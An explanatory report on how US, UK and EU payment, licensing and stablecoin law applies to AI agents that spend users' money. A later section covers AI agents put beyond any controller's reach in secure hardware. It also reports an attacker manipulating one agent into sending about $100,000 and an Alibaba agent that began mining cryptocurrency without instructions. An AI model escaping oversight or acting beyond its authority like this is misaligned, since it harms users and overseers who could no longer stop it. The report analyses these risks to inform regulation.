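The Regulation will enter into force 20 days after publication. Most of it will apply 21 months later, and certain rules on checking payees' names will apply 27 months after entry into force, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. If the Regulation is published in early 2027, the main rules will apply from around the end of 2028. Until then, national laws based on the 2015 Directive govern payments by AI agents.

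The compromise text of April 2026 leaves the authentication rules largely unchanged. Banks could accept two biometric factors if this did not lower security, but software could not use this option because it has no biometrics. The code for an online payment would still have to make the user "aware, at all times, of the amount and the payee". A user who adds a card token to a digital wallet remotely would have to authenticate. If the wallet's operator checks the user's face or fingerprint for later payments, the operator would need an outsourcing agreement with the user's bank. The bank would remain fully liable if the operator failed to apply authentication.

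Under one new provision in the text, a bank could send recurring transfers of varying amounts at the payee's request, without fresh authentication, if the payer had agreed the frequency and amounts with the payee and authenticated the standing instruction once. The refund rules for merchant-initiated payments would apply. The provision is meant to be available as soon as the Regulation enters into force, almost two years before most of the rest. An AI agent that restocks an office from one supplier could use it, but an agent that searches for concert tickets usually could not.

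Users would also be able to set a maximum for each payment method with their bank. Raising the limit online would require strong customer authentication, and the increase would by default take effect only after four hours. A user could reserve one card for the AI agent with a limit of €400 per purchase, and the bank would refuse the €1,900 order. The AI agent could not simply raise the limit to buy the seats before they sold out.

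Companies that provide technical services without holding the money would be liable if they fail to support strong customer authentication. They would have to compensate payees and payment firms for direct financial damage, up to the amount of the transaction, but users could not claim under this rule. Suppose an AI agent's provider qualifies as a technical service provider, and its software prevents the authentication check from running, so a bank has to refund €1,900. The bank could recover up to that amount from the provider. If the check worked but the agent chose overpriced tickets, the provider would owe nothing under this rule.

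The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) on consent, liability and authentication do not mention AI agents. The recital on fraud monitoring mentions AI only as a tool that payment firms should use to detect fraud. The recital that comes closest to addressing the ticket buyer's case states that a payment is not authorized when a third party initiated or changed it without the user's consent. The user could argue that the provider was a third party without consent to spend €1,900. But the recital's example is a criminal who uses fraudulently obtained credentials, so a court could limit the statement to fraud.

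The text is clearer about how banks may respond to AI agents. It would void any contract term that increases the consumer's burden of proof or reduces the card issuer's, so a clause like the one Wells Fargo has introduced in the United States might not be enforceable. Banks could not impose blanket restrictions on licensed firms that initiate payments, although they could block particular requests for documented reasons such as suspected fraud. But the text would forbid these firms to enter an account without identifying themselves, which is what an AI agent does when it logs in with the user's password.

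The European Banking Authority will draft technical standards that specify the exemptions from authentication. It could perhaps use them to accommodate AI agents with bank-enforced limits, without waiting for legislators to amend the Regulation.

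## When the company behind an AI agent needs a license

Whether an AI agent's provider needs a license depends on what it does with the user's money and payment orders. In American law, the main issue is whether it receives or controls the money. British and European law also covers companies that place payment orders without handling the money.

A provider could build the same shopping assistant in three ways. In the signed-order design, the AI agent finds tickets and prepares the payment, the user signs the order, and the software sends it to the user's bank or wallet. In the prepaid design, the user pays the provider $400 in advance, and the provider pays sellers from that balance. In the two-key design, the user keeps stablecoins in a wallet that needs two keys for every payment, and the provider holds one of the keys so it can pause suspicious payments.

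### The federal definition of a money transmitter

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau responsible for preventing money laundering, sets the federal definition of a money transmitter in 31 CFR 1010.100(ff). A money transmitter is a person who accepts currency, funds or other value that substitutes for currency from one person and transmits it to another person or location by any means. The definition also includes "any other person engaged in the transfer of funds", and whether a business meets it depends on the facts. A provider that never receives the money has not accepted it, so it normally falls outside the main definition even if its AI agent chose the seller, the seats and the price.

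Money transmitters must register with FinCEN, run an anti-money-laundering program and report suspicious transactions. The regulation exempts companies that only supply the communication or network services that a money transmitter uses. It also exempts payment processors that meet four conditions, which FinCEN (2013) explained in a ruling on a company with a new payment mechanism. The processor must help customers pay for goods or services, and it must work through a clearance and settlement system that admits only regulated financial institutions. It must also have a formal agreement for the service, and the seller or creditor who receives the money must be a party to that agreement.

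The exemption requires an agreement with the seller, which an AI agent's provider may not have. An online store's card processor has one because the store hired it, but a shopping assistant works for the buyer and may order from a resale site that has no relationship with the assistant's provider. In the prepaid design, the provider could therefore use the exemption only for purchases from sellers it had already signed up.

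Another exemption covers a company that moves money only as an integral part of selling its own goods or services. A provider might qualify by buying the tickets and reselling them to the user, because it would then receive the user's money as a seller. But the user's contract would be with the provider. If the tickets cost more than the $400 the user had authorized, the user's dispute over the sale would also be with the provider, which would have to pay the resale site whatever the outcome.

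### State licenses and the seller's legal agent

State licenses are a heavier burden than federal registration. Cooley (2023) found that every state except Montana licensed money transmission, each under its own law. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors wrote the Money Transmission Modernization Act as a model to reduce the differences. By its count, 31 states have enacted the model in full or in part. Companies licensed in at least one of those states account for 99 percent of reported money transmission. But Cooley's *US States Adopt Model Money Transmission Act, but Harmonization Remains Elusive* (2024) explains that some states took only parts of the model, added their own provisions or interpreted the same wording differently. A nationwide provider still has to check each state's law.

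Under the model act, a company needs a license to receive money for transmission, or to sell or issue payment instruments or stored value. A provider using the prepaid design needs a license because the user's $400 is stored value that the provider will later send to a seller. A licensed company must have a tangible net worth of at least $100,000, post a surety bond, and hold safe assets that cover what it owes its customers.

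Most states exempt a company that collects payments as the seller's legal agent, which lawyers call an "agent of the payee". Under the model act, the seller must have a written agreement directing the company to collect payments and must tell the public that the company does so. The buyer's debt must end as soon as the company receives the money. The payments consultancy Faisal Khan explains that the company is not holding the money "for transmission" because the law treats the seller as already paid.

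Suppose the user pays the provider $1,900 for the tickets, and the provider goes bankrupt before it pays the resale site. If the site had appointed the provider as its legal agent, the user has paid for the tickets and the site bears the loss. Without that appointment, the user may still owe the site $1,900. The capital and bond requirements exist to prevent this kind of loss. A provider that advertises its loyalty to buyers may find it awkward to argue that it was collecting the money for the seller, but a company can act for the buyer in choosing the seats and for the seller in taking the payment.

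A provider can also avoid state licenses by leaving the money with a bank. The model act exempts a bank's service providers if the bank takes on the whole risk of loss and the legal responsibility for paying customers what they are owed. A provider that merely keeps its own cash in a bank account does not qualify. In the prepaid design, the exemption therefore depends largely on whether the bank or the provider owes the user the $400 balance.

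Running a money transmitting business without a required state license can be a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the owner did not know about the requirement. States also have their own powers. Louisiana's version of the model act, for example, lets the state commissioner order a company to stop, impose civil penalties and ask a court for an injunction, according to the National Law Review.

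### Control over a wallet

It is harder to say who has accepted the money when several people hold keys to it. Under its 2019 guidance on digital currencies, FinCEN considers who owns the value, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment system, and whether the company in the middle has total independent control over the value.

A company that holds customers' tokens and moves them on request is a money transmitter, while a person who uses their own wallet software to buy something is not. JD Supra's *FinCEN Issues Convertible Virtual Currency Guidance and Advisory* explains that the provider of a wallet that needs more than one key is not a money transmitter if it only adds its approval at the owner's request and cannot move the money alone. The value must belong to the owner, who starts the payment and supplies part of the credentials. The law firm Covington (2019)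 notes that this result depends on the provider limiting itself to that role, and that offering other services could change it.

FinCEN's reasoning assumes that the user uses the first key. An AI agent that pays without asking the user has to use that key itself. If the agent runs on the provider's servers and the key is stored there, the provider can reach both keys and could empty the wallet. FinCEN would then have good grounds to treat the provider as a money transmitter, even though the user owns the tokens and the wallet nominally needs two signatures. The provider could instead keep the user's key on the user's phone or in secure hardware that its staff cannot open.

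Some states use a broader test for control. The model act's optional chapter on virtual currency defines control as the power to "execute unilaterally or prevent indefinitely" a transaction, and California's Digital Financial Assets Law has a similar definition. A provider whose key is necessary for every payment can prevent payments indefinitely, so it may have control under state law but not under FinCEN's guidance. The provider would lose that power if the user could override its pause after 24 hours, or held two of the three keys in a wallet that required any two to make a payment. A provider might therefore weaken or give up its ability to stop the AI agent's payments to avoid needing a license.

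The criminal statute may apply even to companies that don't control customers' money. In 2024 the federal judge in the prosecution of Roman Storm, a developer of the privacy software Tornado Cash, declined to treat such control as a requirement for a money transmitting business. The Justice Department said the following year that it would not approve some new charges of this kind against developers of truly decentralized software who had no custody or control of users' assets. That policy would offer limited protection to a company that runs a commercial AI agent on its own servers, because its software is unlikely to count as decentralized.

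### The British and European categories

The United Kingdom's payment categories come from European Union directives, so the definitions are much the same in both places. In the European Union, a firm that offers a payment initiation service needs €50,000 of initial capital and insurance against liability for unauthorized and faulty payments.

If the provider receives money, its legal category depends on what it does with that money. In money remittance, a firm receives funds solely to pass a corresponding amount to a payee, without opening a payment account for the payer or the payee. A provider that takes €400 for a specific pair of tickets and forwards it to the seller fits this definition. If the user instead leaves €400 with the provider for whatever the AI agent buys later, the balance may be electronic money. Electronic money is electronically stored value that a company issues in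 exchange for funds, that gives the holder a claim on the company, and that others accept as payment.

A stored balance may be money in an ordinary payment account rather than electronic money. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2024, in a case about the Lithuanian firm ABC Projektai, that a firm does not issue electronic money merely because it holds a customer's funds before receiving a payment order. The provider needs a license in either case, but the required initial capital is €350,000 for an electronic money institution and €125,000 for a firm that runs payment accounts.

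The law excludes technical service providers, which are companies that support payments, for example by processing data or verifying identities, without ever possessing the money. An AI company that places payment orders with users' banks cannot rely on this exclusion, even if it never possesses the money, because the exclusion expressly leaves out payment initiation.

A separate exclusion covers commercial agents, who have an agreement to negotiate or conclude a sale on behalf of only the payer or only the payee. It applies even if they handle the money. An AI shopping service comes close to this description because it chooses goods for the buyer and pays for them. But a provider that also takes a commission from the resale site would have trouble showing that it acts only for the buyer. A provider that claimed the exclusion would also have to say that it negotiates or concludes purchases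 on the user's behalf. In a dispute over the extra $1,500, the user could cite that statement as evidence that the provider was their legal agent and owed them loyalty and obedience.

European legislators have been trying for years to narrow the commercial agent exclusion because online marketplaces relied on it to handle large sums without a license. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for the new Payment Services Regulation included a requirement that the agreement give the buyer or seller real scope to negotiate. A user who accepts standard terms and types a request into a chat window might not have that scope.

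### One product, three results

The table assumes that the provider runs the product as a business and does not qualify for a special exemption.

| Design | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed orders | Usually no license | Payment initiation license if the software places the bank order | Same as in the United Kingdom |
| Prepaid balance | State licenses, and usually federal registration | Payment or electronic money license | Same as in the United Kingdom |
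| Two keys | Usually no federal registration, but some states may require a license | Possibly registration now, and authorization from October 2027 | Possibly a crypto custody license |

American and European law differ most clearly on the signed-order design. An American provider can choose the seller, write the order and send it to the user's bank without becoming a money transmitter, because it never accepts the money. In Europe, sending that order is a payment initiation service, which requires a license. The user's signature does not remove that requirement, because every payment initiation service acts at the user's request.

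A European provider can avoid needing a license by leaving payments to the user or a licensed firm. Buckingham Capital Consulting, a British consultancy, gives the example of an AI procurement platform that finds suppliers and recommends purchases, then sends the user to their own bank to approve and complete each payment. A provider can also supply its technology to a licensed firm that places the orders. The consultancy says the position is more complicated when the provider contracts directly with customers and its AI agent initiates, controls or executes their payments. If the user pays by card and the software only gives the seller a token, the provider is probably supplying a technical service.

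A company that uses the prepaid design needs a license almost everywhere, but small balances can be exempt from some US federal rules. FinCEN excludes prepaid programs that limit each customer to $1,000 a day and do not allow international payments, transfers between customers or reloading from sources other than banks. These limits are meant to deter money laundering, but a provider that kept to them could not have paid $1,900 for the tickets. State law would still apply to the $400 balance.

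The European Union's crypto regulation covers safekeeping or controlling clients' tokens or the means of access to them, such as keys. In the two-key design, every payment needs both keys, so the provider can stop a payment but cannot make one alone. It is unclear whether that counts as control. In Britain, companies that safeguard customers' tokens or keys already have to register under the money laundering rules. A fuller licensing regime starts in October 2027, with a test based on whether the firm can bring about a transfer. A provider that can only refuse its signature has a good argument that it needs no license under that test, but the argument fails if the AI agent on its servers can also use the user's key.

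### The Financial Conduct Authority's November 2026 guidance

British regulators have gone further than most in telling AI companies that these categories apply to them. On October 30, 2026, the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to AI agents that work for individual consumers. On November 16, the DRCF's joint letter (2026) to the Chancellor and other ministers set out what the regulators expect of companies that offer such agents.

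The regulators were not entirely satisfied with those companies. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the letter as saying that some firms had come forward early but that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Loosemore expects the warning to apply to all the big technology companies and mentions Muse, Meta's personal AI agent.

The Financial Conduct Authority's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on November 24, sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists the activities that may need authorization: payment services, certain information services, financial promotions, credit broking or intermediation, and financial advice. An AI agent that compares loans, recommends one and applies for it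 could involve several of these activities, each with its own rules.

According to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026), a company comes closer to needing a license when its product moves from giving information to making transactions, moving money, arranging borrowing or deciding on investments. The UK regulator warned that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorization, because Parliament sets the boundary. A company's description of itself has no legal effect on whether it initiates payments.

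Some products will need authorization at launch, and others will need it only after their functions expand. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an application that at first only presents financial information and later gains further functions. The ticket assistant might start by recommending seats, then fill in the payment page, then order transfers from the user's bank. The provider could add the last step in a routine software update, and it would need a license from the moment it offered that function to customers. The Authority plans to keep assessing such services as they change.

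The guidance also puts pressure on providers through the firms they depend on. The Authority asked licensed firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an AI agent or made from a wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. It expects them to find out whether they are dealing with an AI agent and what the user has allowed it to do. A bank that takes this seriously may refuse orders from an unlicensed provider before the Authority investigates the provider.

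Business Quarter reports that separate guidance for consumers describes several ways to give an AI agent authority, including approving each transaction and setting limits in advance. The Authority also encourages consumers to check what protection they would have if a transaction went wrong. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because that protection depends partly on whether the provider needs a license, which the provider may not know.

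### Software vendors or financial firms

Providers can reasonably argue that they are software vendors. American and European rules both exempt companies that only supply tools, and nobody thinks a web browser's maker needs a license because people pay bills with it. In the signed-order design, the user makes the final decision and a licensed bank moves the money, so a second license may add cost without much extra protection. The cost would fall hardest on small companies, which cannot easily afford lawyers in dozens of states. Perplexity made a similar argument when Amazon sued it.

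Regulators can answer that an AI agent, unlike a browser, chooses the seller and decides to spend $1,900. The agent's provider also usually keeps running it, whereas a company that sells a copy of a program has little to do with how the customer later uses it. Consumers may also assume that a service that pays their bills has the same safeguards as a bank. According to Albu, the Authority is concerned that AI agents make it less clear which activities are regulated and what protection consumers receive.

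Firms and regulators both want the law to depend on what an AI system does. In discussions with the DRCF, firms asked regulators to consider a system's function and degree of autonomy, rather than rely on a blunt label such as "agentic", and to set duties that fit the risk.

But the payment statutes apply to listed activities, such as receiving money, issuing a balance or placing an order, regardless of how much autonomy the AI agent has. The list does not include deciding which tickets to buy, although that decision caused the $1,500 overspend. A provider can therefore let its AI agent buy anything without needing an American license, as long as the money goes straight from the user to the seller, while a provider whose agent pays only one approved supplier from a prepaid balance may need dozens. Since Parliament sets the boundary, as the Authority points out, the Authority also cannot require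 a license for an activity just because an AI agent makes it riskier.

In Britain, a general-purpose AI company could also argue that it doesn't need authorization because its chatbot mostly answers questions and writes code, and makes only occasional bank transfers. Payment services need authorization only when a company provides them as a regular occupation or business activity, and the Authority's existing guidance excludes some services that are ancillary to another business. The argument would be weak if the company advertised payments as a feature or earned a fee from each one.

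According to Freshfields, the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance for the Authority, found that the current framework provides a strong foundation but that the regulatory perimeter will come under increasing pressure as AI systems begin to act for consumers. It recommended a "disciplined and progressive" adaptation. Aveni, which sells AI software to financial firms, reports that the review called for examining how the business test and the rules on financial promotions and arranging transactions apply to general-purpose AI. Aveni has an interest in the outcome because its customers are licensed firms that would compete with unlicensed chatbots.

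### What would settle the question

In the United States, FinCEN could resolve much of the uncertainty with one published ruling. Companies can describe their business and ask FinCEN how it would classify them, and similar companies can rely on the answer once FinCEN publishes it. The most useful request would come from a two-key wallet provider whose AI agent uses the user's key on the provider's servers. FinCEN would have to decide whether the provider has total independent control when it can technically access the key but has promised not to use it. A ruling would not bind the states, which would need to agree on whether the power to pause a payment counts as control.

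The Financial Conduct Authority could add worked examples to its manual on the regulatory perimeter. Providers can use a list of activities that may need authorization to find the relevant rules, but they also need to know how those rules apply. For instance, an example could show whether a chatbot that sends a user's signed order to the bank is a payment initiation service, and whether the answer changes if a licensed partner transmits the order. The Authority could develop such examples through its planned Agentic Policy Sprint, a series of discussions among providers, financial firms and policymakers, but Stan reports that the Authority has not set a date for it. If the sprint showed that risky products fell outside every category, Parliament or the Treasury would have to change the law.

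The European Banking Authority and the European Commission can publish answers to questions about the EU payment directives, which would be quicker than another amendment to the new Regulation. They should clarify early whether the commercial agent exclusion covers AI shopping services. If it does, providers could hold and spend users' money without a payment license or a duty to keep that money separate from their own.

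Enforcement might come before any of this. The Financial Conduct Authority has said that it will intervene if necessary when companies offer regulated services without authorization. A case against a provider that openly held customers' balances would be easy to win, but other providers would learn little from it. A case against a provider that held no money but let its AI agent place bank orders would test the software vendor argument. The provider would probably have to argue that its users, not the company, had placed every order.

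## Stablecoins and AI agents that hold their own keys

Most licensing rules apply to a company that receives money, controls it or places orders to move it. An AI agent that holds the keys to a stablecoin wallet can pay a seller without involving any such company. Legal duties then fall mainly on the firm that issued the stablecoin and on whoever runs the agent. If nobody runs the agent any more, courts have only a few loosely similar cases to draw on.

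### Who has the key and who can freeze the tokens

A wallet begins with a private key, a long random number that software can generate in a fraction of a second. The software then calculates the wallet's address from the key. An AI agent that has the key can sign payments from that address and so spend the balance, although it cannot legally own the balance.

| Type of wallet | Who generates the key | Where the key stays | Who can take back control |
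|---|---|---|---|
| Simple wallet | The user's software or the AI agent | In a file that the AI agent can read | Anyone with a copy of the key, by moving the money first |
| Provider's wallet | The provider | On the provider's servers | The provider |
| Smart-contract wallet | The user makes a main key and gives the AI agent a limited one | In two separate places | The user, by canceling the limited key |
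| Secure hardware | The hardware | Inside the chip | Possibly nobody |

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a smart-contract wallet can check each payment against rules, such as a cap on total spending, before the payment goes through. A user can also keep the money in their own wallet and grant the AI agent an allowance from it. A $400 cap of either kind would have stopped the $1,900 ticket purchase. But it would not stop a bad $395 purchase, and the paper lists misuse of valid permissions among the main unsolved problems.

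The case in the last row of the table causes the most legal difficulty. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes processors with an isolated section that can hide a program and its data. If an AI agent runs in that section and its key never leaves, even the person who launched the agent may be unable to read the key or change the program.

The stablecoin's issuer can also freeze an AI agent's tokens. Major stablecoins are smart contracts that let the issuer block an address, and the tokens then stay there because the key can no longer move them. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that obscures where cryptocurrency came from, and the American company Circle then froze about $75,000 of its stablecoin, USDC, at Tornado Cash addresses. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer who could freeze them, so an agent that swaps its stablecoins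 for either before the freeze can keep spending.

### The issuer's duties under the GENIUS Act

Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first federal statute on stablecoins, in July 2025. In *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System*, Circle's president, Heath Tarbert (2026), told the House Financial Services Committee that the act requires issuers to hold a dollar of specified safe assets for every dollar of tokens, redeem tokens at face value, publish what their reserves contain, and comply with anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws. Holders get no deposit insurance.

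Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The Act takes effect on January 18, 2027, or 120 days after the main federal regulators issue their final rules, whichever comes first. Regulators missed a separate deadline to finish the rules within a year of enactment, as PYMNTS's *OCC Races the Clock to Finish GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rules* reports. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published its final rule in October 2026, less than 120 days before January 18, so the January date applies.

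That rule covers reserves, redemption, custody and supervision. It leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking with the Treasury (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026). The Federal Reserve was further behind, asking for comments on its own proposal only in late September (Campbell, *Fed proposes stablecoin rules under GENIUS Act*, 2026).

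The unfinished rules matter most for AI agents because they determine when an issuer must identify a holder or stop a payment. Under a proposal that FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office issued in April 2026, an issuer would need the technical ability to block illegal transactions. It would also have to obey any lawful order to seize, freeze or destroy tokens, according to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) point out that the duty to block would extend beyond an issuer's own customers to the secondary market, where holders, including an AI agent buying tickets, pay each other.

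The duty to monitor transactions would be much narrower. The law firm Sidley notes that issuers would not have to monitor secondary-market payments or file suspicious activity reports on them. In June the agencies proposed that issuers identify only the customers they serve directly. Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, reports that the agencies considered it unfeasible to identify every holder. An AI agent could therefore receive USDC from one stranger and pay it to another without Circle having to find out who ran the agent. For the agent to redeem the tokens with Circle for dollars, a person or company would have to become Circle's customer.

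None of this would recover the ticket buyer's money. The Act lets holders redeem the tokens they have, but gives them no claim to tokens they have spent. The resale site also broke no law, so a court would have no reason to freeze its wallet. If a thief had taken the $1,900, the user would have to trace the tokens and persuade a court or agency to issue an order identifying them before the thief swapped them for something else.

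The Act also restricts companies that sell stablecoins to the public, and from July 2028 it bars them from selling any tokens from unlicensed issuers. *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the Treasury proposed in August to extend liability to exchanges. But an AI agent that earns offshore stablecoins by selling data doesn't have to buy them from an exchange.

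### European and British rules

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has applied to stablecoins since June 2024. Only a bank or an electronic money institution may issue a token that tracks a single official currency. Holders can redeem it at face value at any time, and issuers may not pay interest on it. The issuer must keep at least 30 percent of the money it receives in separate bank accounts. Tarbert concedes that Europe for a while had more detailed rules than the United States for digital dollars issued by American companies.

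The Regulation has no equally explicit requirement that issuers be able to freeze tokens, though European sanctions law can require them to. It also excludes fully decentralized services that have no intermediary. When an AI agent that holds its own keys pays for its user's tickets, the issuer is therefore usually the only regulated firm involved.

Under a related regulation, when a customer transfers more than €1,000 to or from such a wallet through an exchange, the exchange must check whether the customer owns or controls the address. A user who sends €1,900 to a wallet whose key only the AI agent holds may find this hard to prove, because the user owns the money but cannot sign a test message from the address.

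British payment law does not yet cover payments in stablecoins. In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation*, the Treasury plans to extend the law to stablecoins issued in Britain under a new licensing regime and treat them as "money-like". Firms would need the Financial Conduct Authority's permission to add these stablecoins, but could then offer the same payment services in them as in pounds. The Treasury also asks how the rules should accommodate smart contracts and whether existing conduct rules suit stablecoin payments.

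Stablecoins from abroad would remain ordinary cryptoassets, outside payment law, unless the Treasury formally recognized the issuing country's rules as achieving similar results. This could matter a great deal, because Tarbert cites an estimate that about 98 percent of stablecoin value is in dollars. If the Treasury did not recognize American rules, an AI agent that chose USDC over a British token to save a small fee could put its user outside payment law. The choice would matter less with a self-custodied wallet, because no payment firm would owe the user a refund either way.

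### FinCEN's four factors when the AI agent has the key

Under FinCEN's 2019 guidance, whether someone is a money transmitter depends on four factors: ownership, storage, direct access to the payment system and independent control. The answer is clear when a user runs an AI agent on a home computer and it pays for tickets from the user's own wallet. The user owns the tokens, and the blockchain records them at the user's address. The software sends the payment straight to the network, and no company can move the money. There is no money transmitter, so nobody has to verify identities or report suspicious payments.

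The factors work poorly for an AI agent with no controller because the first depends on the value belonging to somebody. FinCEN anticipated part of the problem in its discussion of decentralized applications, programs that run on many computers without a single administrator. If such a program accepts and transmits value for other people, FinCEN treats it like a cryptocurrency vending machine. The program, its owners or operators, or both can count as the money transmitter, even if the program makes no profit.

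Placing a legal duty on the program itself achieves little, since software can't register with FinCEN or pay a fine. An AI agent that buys and sells only for its own account also doesn't transmit money for others, so it could run a fraudulent shop without being a money transmitter.

### How an AI agent could outlast its controller

An AI agent might lose its controller by accident, for example if the only person with access dies. The person who launched it could also give up control deliberately by locking the program inside secure hardware and keeping no way to change it. To keep running, the agent would have to earn enough to pay for a computer and an AI model.

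*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that an AI agent with its own keys is more dangerous than one with a bank account. It groups the harms under three headings. "Autonomy" means that nobody may be able to stop the AI agent or reverse what it does. "Anonymity" means that investigators may not be able to connect an address with a particular AI agent, or even tell whether an AI agent or a human is using it. "Automaticity" means that smart contracts pay out as soon as someone meets their conditions, which could help an AI agent hire strangers, including criminals, who would not otherwise trust it to pay.

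Their real examples are less dramatic. An AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give someone $100 of cryptocurrency but sent about $450,000. An attacker got another agent, AIxbt, to send about $100,000. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an AI agent they were developing had begun mining cryptocurrency without instructions. These incidents are good evidence that mistakes and attacks can be expensive, but weak evidence about AI agents that nobody can stop, because people were still running all three.

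Marino and Juels recommend testing AI agents for these abilities before release, limiting their spending, using wallets that require a human's signature, and creating ways to shut down smart contracts. They acknowledge that the harms are milder because issuers can freeze stablecoins and exchanges can identify customers. The argument is therefore stronger for bitcoin and ether than for USDC.

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of AI agents without a controller. Tools for building them exist. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS and Oasis that lets developers run AI agents in secure hardware across a decentralized network. But Allen and colleagues conclude that AI and cryptocurrency are still "in the very early stages of meaningful integration", and leave open which threats from unstoppable AI agents are realistic. Even Truth Terminal, a chatbot famous for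 becoming a cryptocurrency millionaire, has a human creator, Andy Ayrey, who has managed its wallet. AI agents without a controller are probably rare, though the anonymity that worries Marino and Juels would also keep them out of any count.

### Making the deployer pay

Suppose a developer launches an AI agent that resells concert tickets for stablecoins, then destroys the only key that could shut it down. A year later, the agent charges a fan $1,900 for two tickets that don't exist. The developer is the most obvious person for the fan to sue, because the developer created the risk and chose to make it permanent.

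Courts have punished developers who tried to put software beyond anyone's control. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev, a developer of Tornado Cash, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He had argued that nobody could stop criminals from using the program, but the judges answered that he and his colleagues had designed it that way. Pertsev appealed.

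The American case against Roman Storm, another of its developers, has been less conclusive. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on the other two charges. No appeals court has yet reviewed the conviction. Prosecutors also relied on the website and other services that Storm's group kept running, so the case does not show what happens to a developer who ends all involvement.

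Developers can point to *Risley v. Uniswap* (2023), in which investors sued the company behind a cryptocurrency exchange program over fraudulent tokens that strangers had sold through it. The judge, who also presides over Storm's case, dismissed the suit and compared it to blaming the developer of a self-driving car because someone used the car to rob a bank. The comparison helps the ticket developer less, because the AI agent cheated the fan on its own, without a stranger using it to do so.

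A negligence claim would therefore be fairly strong if the developer knew that the AI agent sometimes invented tickets and released it anyway. It would be weaker if the developer had taken sensible precautions and lost control of the agent through a theft. In either case, the fan would have to find the developer, who may have used a false name and spent the profits.

### Making those who govern or profit pay

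If the AI agent has issued its own tokens, the fan could pursue the people who hold them. The main precedent is *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*. The company bZeroX ran a program for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money, which American law required it to register. In 2021 its founders transferred control to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group whose members vote with tokens on how to run the software. The founders had suggested that this would protect the program from regulators.

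The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, fined the company and its founders $250,000 and sued the DAO. It delivered the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website. The judge ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association that the Commission could sue. Nobody appeared to defend it, and in June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542, stop trading and take down its website.

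The court decided the case by default judgment, so it tested few of the arguments that token holders might have raised. It imposed the penalty on the organization rather than on each member, although the Commission had argued that members who voted were personally responsible. One commissioner dissented from that theory, partly because it would penalize people for taking part in governance.

A later case, *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), went somewhat further. A federal judge in California let a claim proceed against large investors who had allegedly helped run the organization. The judge treated them as possible general partners, who can be personally liable for a partnership's debts. The judge dismissed the claim against another investor because the complaint did not describe meaningful participation.

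Whether the ticket seller's token holders are liable therefore depends partly on what their tokens let them do. Holders who can vote to change the AI agent's instructions or shut it down look like the members of Ooki DAO. They collectively control the agent, though control is spread among them. People who only bought a token hoping its price would rise have much less to do with the missing tickets, and no court has clearly held that seeking a profit is enough by itself to make a holder liable.

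### When the fan can find nobody to sue

*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) is the ruling that best fits an AI agent with neither a deployer nor voters. The Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash covered smart contracts that its developers could no longer change. The relevant statute lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest, but a federal appeals court held that these contracts were not property because nobody could own them or prevent others from using them. The judges recognized that criminals benefited from the software, but left it to Congress to change the statute. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

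By the same reasoning, the government might not be able to impose such sanctions on the code of an AI agent that nobody can alter. But the decision concerned one statute, and its reasoning does not extend to the AI agent's money, because the fan's $1,900 in USDC is property no matter who has the key. American prosecutors can bring a civil forfeiture case against property itself, without a human defendant, and victims can then ask the government for a share. Circle could carry out the resulting order even though no court could make the AI agent obey one.

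This remedy depends on someone finding the money in time. Prosecutors are unlikely to pursue a $1,900 fraud unless there are many victims, and freezing one address does not stop an AI agent that can generate another. A court could also order the company hosting the AI agent, or the one supplying its model, to cut it off. That should work well if the agent runs on a single cloud provider, but less well if it runs on a network of anonymous computers.

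### A traceable person behind each AI agent

The House Financial Services Committee discussed the problem at a hearing on September 2, 2026. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* reports that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, wanted a legally traceable person behind every AI agent operating in finance. Tarbert had written in his testimony that payments by AI agents do not remove the need for "legal identity, human accountability, or supervision".

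Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, asked what might have happened without American stablecoin rules. Tarbert answered that AI agents might have used offshore dollar tokens with weaker backing, or that another currency might have become the standard for payments between machines. Circle has a commercial interest in that argument because it competes with offshore issuers. Steil also asked whether smart contracts that trigger payments between AI agents needed more work. Tarbert said they did, and that the industry was in the "early innings".

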